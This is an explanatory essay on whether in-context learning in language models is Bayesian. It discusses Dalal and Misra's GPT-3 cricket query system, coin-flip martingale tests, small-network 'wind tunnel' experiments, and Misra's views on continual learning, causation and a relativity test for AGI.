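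*In-Context Learning for Robots*, a September 2026 survey, distinguishes choosing a familiar task, combining known relations, and inferring a new rule. Most of the cricket queries seem to combine known relations, since they apply a known kind of translation to new field names. The odd rule that sends a team's batting average to the bowling view is closer to a new rule. *Beyond Prediction* (October 2026) breaks a task into components and measures which of them a model recovers from the examples. It also checks whether the examples identify the task uniquely. The four pairs in the failed cricket trial did not, and a person given them would have had to guess how the query language expressed a defeat.

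Much newer models can still struggle with unfamiliar notations. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports that they code much worse in programming languages they do not know. In tests on Cangjie, a recent language from Huawei, a system that explored the language and checked its own work did better than retrieval or further training. The best agents now code almost as well in some rare languages as in familiar ones. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), six agents scored between 5 and 98.8 out of 100 on Brainfuck, a language written entirely in punctuation marks. But these languages are rare rather than new, and an agent can work on a problem over a whole session, whereas GPT-3 had to produce a cricket query in a single completion.

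*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) raises a harder problem for the Bayesian explanation. Updating can only raise the probability of an answer that the prior allows. The paper describes a simple learner trained on 16 versions of a small numerical task. The ideal Bayesian solution for that training treats every new prompt as one of those 16 versions, or as a mixture of them, so it would not be expected to handle a seventeenth. Yet the learner went through a stage in which it could handle unseen versions, and memorized the 16 only later.

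If GPT-3's prior had included only the languages in its training text, no number of examples could have taught it Misra's new query language. Its prior may have covered components that could combine into new languages, as the Stanford post suggests. Or its training may have fallen short of the Bayesian ideal in a way that helped it learn the language. Dalal and Misra's cricket experiment is compatible with both explanations.

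## What Misra concluded later, and how it has been tested

### Can anything be called Bayesian?

When Dalal and Misra first described in-context learning as Bayesian updating, some readers replied that almost anything could be called Bayesian. On The a16z Show, Misra attributed this partly to an old dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians, but granted that the critics might "have a point". The first paper had shown probabilities changing in a way that resembled Bayesian updating, but not that they changed by the right amounts.

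Bayes' rule determines how a prior turns into a posterior, but not which prior to use. Dalal and Misra's two priors gave very different results after the same three examples, so a model that matched either would have fitted the theory. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for a property that Bayesian predictions must have whatever the prior, or by training a model on a task where they set the prior themselves.

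### Tests with coin flips

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for such a property. Their test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips and gives heads a 60% chance on the next one. The experimenters then let the model generate ten flips of its own, add them to the prompt, and ask for another prediction. If they repeat this many times, the predictions should still average 60%, because the invented flips contain no news about the coin. This is the martingale property:

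`P(flip n+1 is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n+k is heads | first n flips)`

Falck and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3, along with GPT-3.5 and, in some trials, GPT-4. After 50 observed flips, most of the models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. They failed more often when they generated 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main trial except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a task about patients' symptoms, written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

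These results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these models, but an approximate version is harder to rule out. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step adds up. If it were 1% per flip, the chance of at least one error would be 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100, so a good approximation could pass the short test and fail the long one. The bell-curve failures are harder to explain this way, because they appeared within 50 generated numbers.

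Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closest to Bayesian behavior on coin flips. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse. The GPT-3 that Misra used in 2020 had no such training, so it may have fit the theory better than its successors do.

A year later, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They first measured the models' priors with 50 differently worded prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model favored heads. Describing the coin's bias in words helped little. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt described. Example flips helped much more. Including three in the prompt improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not eliminate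 the error. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

However, the models' updating differed somewhat from the usual Bayesian calculation for a single coin, which gives every flip equal weight. In one trial, where the coin came up heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50, the models' predictions fitted better if older flips counted for less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best fit multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by 0.88 at each new flip, so a flip kept about 28% of its weight after ten more. For the instruction-trained version, the factor was 0.47, so a flip kept about 10% of its weight after three more.

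Dalal and Misra's formula has no such fading, because each example permanently adds one to a count. The critics' original objection, to choosing assumptions after seeing the results, would also apply to a defender who said that the models allow for a coin that changes, as this one did. Gupta and colleagues say only that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

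Their results also bear on Dalal and Misra's suggestion that larger models adapt more easily. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little clear difference, and the largest model was often worse at using the flips. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases, but that their predictions were often overconfident, moving too far towards 0 or 1. Smaller models' predictions tended to stay too close to the middle.

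### The wind tunnels

Misra answered the critics by running experiments in which he could set the prior. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra introduced "Bayesian wind tunnels", small training tasks whose correct posterior they could calculate exactly. For each task they trained networks from scratch, most with only a few million parameters, and compared the predictions with the correct posterior at every step.

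In the main two tasks, a network had to work out a random one-to-one mapping or track a hidden state. The mapping task pairs each of 20 symbols with another. The network sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the partner of the next symbol. Since no partner can occur twice, the correct prediction divides the probability equally among those not yet used. After 16 pairs, four partners remain and each has a 25% chance. The uncertainty, or entropy, is then 2 bits:

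`entropy = log2(number of partners not yet used)`

There are about 2.4 quintillion possible mappings, and each training sequence uses a new one, so a small network cannot succeed by memorizing them.

In the hidden-state task, a process moves at random among five states and produces one of five symbols at each step. The network is given the symbols but not the states. The start of the prompt gives the probability of each move and each symbol. These probabilities change with every sequence, which again prevents memorizing. At each step, the correct method calculates how likely the process is to have moved to each state, then adjusts those probabilities according to how likely each state is to produce the latest symbol.

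A transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits on the mapping task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden-state task. Its error on the hidden-state task rose to 0.029 bits when the sequences were two and a half times as long as in training. Different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions, which matched closely too.

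They added a regression task and a recall test, in which the network is given a list of paired items and must supply the partner of one of them. They then compared four kinds of network. A transformer has an attention mechanism that lets it look back at any earlier token. An LSTM, an older design, reads a sequence in order and keeps a running memory. Mamba, a newer design, also keeps a running memory but selects what to store according to the input. A plain feed-forward network has neither attention nor a running memory.

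| Network | Error on mapping (bits) | Error on hidden state (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | not listed |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs forward as a hidden state changes, and finding earlier items by their content. Transformers had all three. Mamba had the first two but took longer to learn the third and never fully learned it, the LSTM had only the first, and the feed-forward network had none. Translating a cricket question depends heavily on the third ability, because the model has to find the solved pairs in the prompt that match parts of the new question.

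The mapping task is a fairly weak test of inference, because a network can solve it by crossing off used symbols, and even the LSTM solved it almost perfectly. The hidden-state task is harder, but the transformer's accuracy on it depended greatly on how the researchers set up the network. The comparison transformer had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the headline figure of 0.000075, although the two networks were almost the same size. According to the paper, the better one was optimized for the task. Mamba was more accurate than the transformer in the like-for-like comparison.

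Misra told The a16z Show that the ability comes from the architecture, while the data determine which tasks a model learns. The paper's theory gives training a larger role, because any network that minimizes its prediction error perfectly will provably give the Bayesian posterior for the tasks it trained on. The experiments show that a small transformer can get very close to that ideal, which counters the charge that "Bayesian" is only a loose description. But they cover tasks that the network had trained on many thousands of times, whereas GPT-3 had never trained on Misra's query language.

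Misra also said on the show that others, whom Misra did not name, had successfully repeated the wind-tunnel experiments. As further support, Misra mentioned recent work at Google that trained language models to update in a Bayesian way. That work could equally suggest that the models did not update this way well enough before.

### What carries over to large models

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary language, so the same test is impossible there. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra looked in larger models for internal patterns like those in the small networks. In most of the larger models, they found versions of one such pattern, a direction in the model's internal numbers along which position tracks uncertainty. They say they do not claim that large models compute true Bayesian posteriors for natural language.

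They also gave five models a simple task whose correct answer could be calculated. Each prompt had up to eight words labelled positive or negative, followed by a word to classify. The average entropy error ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with less than 0.1 bits in the wind tunnels. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses, the internal pattern had almost no relation to the correct uncertainty.

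When Agarwal and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from five layers of a Pythia model, the correlation between that direction and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but accuracy on the labelling task changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not carry it out. Their largest conventional model had 12 billion parameters, so their evidence does not cover models as large as GPT-3 or today's leading models.

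*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up closer to the cricket problem, tested whether a transformer could work out what kind of rule it was dealing with. One test used mappings on 16 numbers arranged in a circle. Each mapping was either random or a rotation, which shifts every number by the same amount. If both kinds are equally likely initially, a second pair that fits the same rotation as the first makes the odds 15 to 1 in favor of a rotation, and a third makes them 15 × 14, or 210 to 1. A small transformer learned to follow these odds closely, with an average error of 0.12 bits.

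The network failed when the researchers gave the numbers new, arbitrary names in every sequence, even though a key at the start explained them. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger still had an error of 1.17 bits. Arbitrary names caused no trouble when they stayed the same throughout training. A network could learn to read the key perfectly, but when it had to read the key and then add, it got only 18.6% right, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Arbitrary names also did no harm when the rule was simply that symbols swap places in pairs, because the network could match symbols without doing arithmetic.

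GPT-3 had already learned the English words in Misra's field names, and most of the translation was matching. The small networks' results suggest that GPT-3 might have handled meaningless field names in simple queries but done poorly when it had to calculate with them. This is a guess, because GPT-3 was far larger than those networks and had much broader training.

Dalal and colleagues also tried the swapping rule on five commercial models, none of them current. As evidence accumulated, the models' uncertainty fell and their probabilities moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amounts. The smallest average error was 0.55 bits, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about 0.01 for the specially trained network. The researchers say the comparison is unfair, because they could only estimate the commercial models' probabilities and those models had no training on the task.

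### What the cricket system says about memory

On The a16z Show, Misra uses AskCricinfo to explain that a language model's weights stay fixed after training. GPT-3 retained nothing about the query language between calls, so the software had to send solved examples every time. A language model can adapt during a conversation, but when the conversation ends, it loses what it picked up. People keep what they learn because their brains go on changing.

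The description is accurate for GPT-3, but the cricket system as a whole had a lasting memory in its store of 1,500 solved questions. If its makers had added a corrected translation after a mistake, later prompts could have included it, and the system would have improved with no change to GPT-3's weights. The example therefore shows that GPT-3 could not remember by itself, but not that a system built around a frozen model cannot learn.

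Going beyond the cricket project, Misra argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need two advances that making present models bigger will not supply. The first is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing after training without erasing what it already knows. The second is a move from correlation to causation.

### Causation and the relativity test

Misra's account of causation relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of reasoning. Association is noticing that things go together, intervention is predicting what will happen if someone acts, and counterfactual reasoning is working out what would have happened otherwise. Misra says that deep learning remains at the level of association. Misra's example of reasoning beyond that level is a person who dodges a thrown pen. In Misra's view, the person quickly simulates the pen's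 path mentally and does not calculate probabilities.

Misra links this to the difference between Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable data are, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces them. The digits of pi look statistically random, yet a short program can generate them all. Misra thinks current models find statistical patterns in data but don't find the short program that generates the data.

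The wind tunnel results do not support such a sharp division. The network that learned rotations had found a short arithmetical rule, and it used that rule over trillions of arbitrary mappings when the evidence fitted. Misra could fairly answer that the researchers had built rotations into the training data, so the network selected a rule it had already seen rather than inventing one.

Misra's best-known test is meant to show whether a model can invent. They propose training one only on physics from before about 1915 and seeing whether it can come up with the theory of relativity. If it can, Misra says, "then we have AGI". They expect it to fail because it would treat evidence against Newton as an anomaly among the many texts that agree with him. Einstein succeeded by creating a new representation of space and time.

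The test Misra describes needs tightening. They give the cutoff as 1916 or 1911, but Einstein published special relativity in 1905, so the training text would already include it, leaving only general relativity, the 1915 theory of gravity, to discover. Among the clues Misra lists, Mercury's odd orbit was known and unexplained at the time. Black holes and the bending of light by galaxies were later derived from the theory, so they could not have been clues to it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1915 than current models train on.

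### Knuth's problem and new representations

When Misra made these arguments in March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth had just described using a language model on a problem about Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. By Misra's account, the model solved one odd-numbered case after another and kept notes on what it learned each time, but eventually got stuck, and Knuth wrote the general proof. Misra said this confirmed their view. They described the notes as a makeshift form of continual learning and said the relevant mathematics was already well represented in the training data. They argued that with enough computing power the model could find the right connections, but Knuth had to supply the new representation.

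In Misra's account, the human took the decisive last step. If a model took that step itself in proving a major result, the proof would count against any suggestion that AI needs continual learning or a new architecture before it can make major discoveries. It would be weaker evidence against Misra's narrower claim about new representations if it settled a question that people had already posed, in terms that mathematicians already accepted. But the line between connecting old ideas and creating a new representation is unclear. General relativity used a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed in the 19th century, so by a strict enough standard Einstein was also connecting existing ideas.

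Misra would need to say in advance what counts as a new representation for the claim to be testable. A model that passed a tightened version of the relativity test would refute their prediction directly. So would a proof whose central concept specialists could not find in earlier work, if records showed that the model had introduced it without a human hint. The claim about continual learning needs different evidence. If a model with frozen weights and good notes could master a new field over several months as well as a person does, that would show that learning does not require changing the weights.
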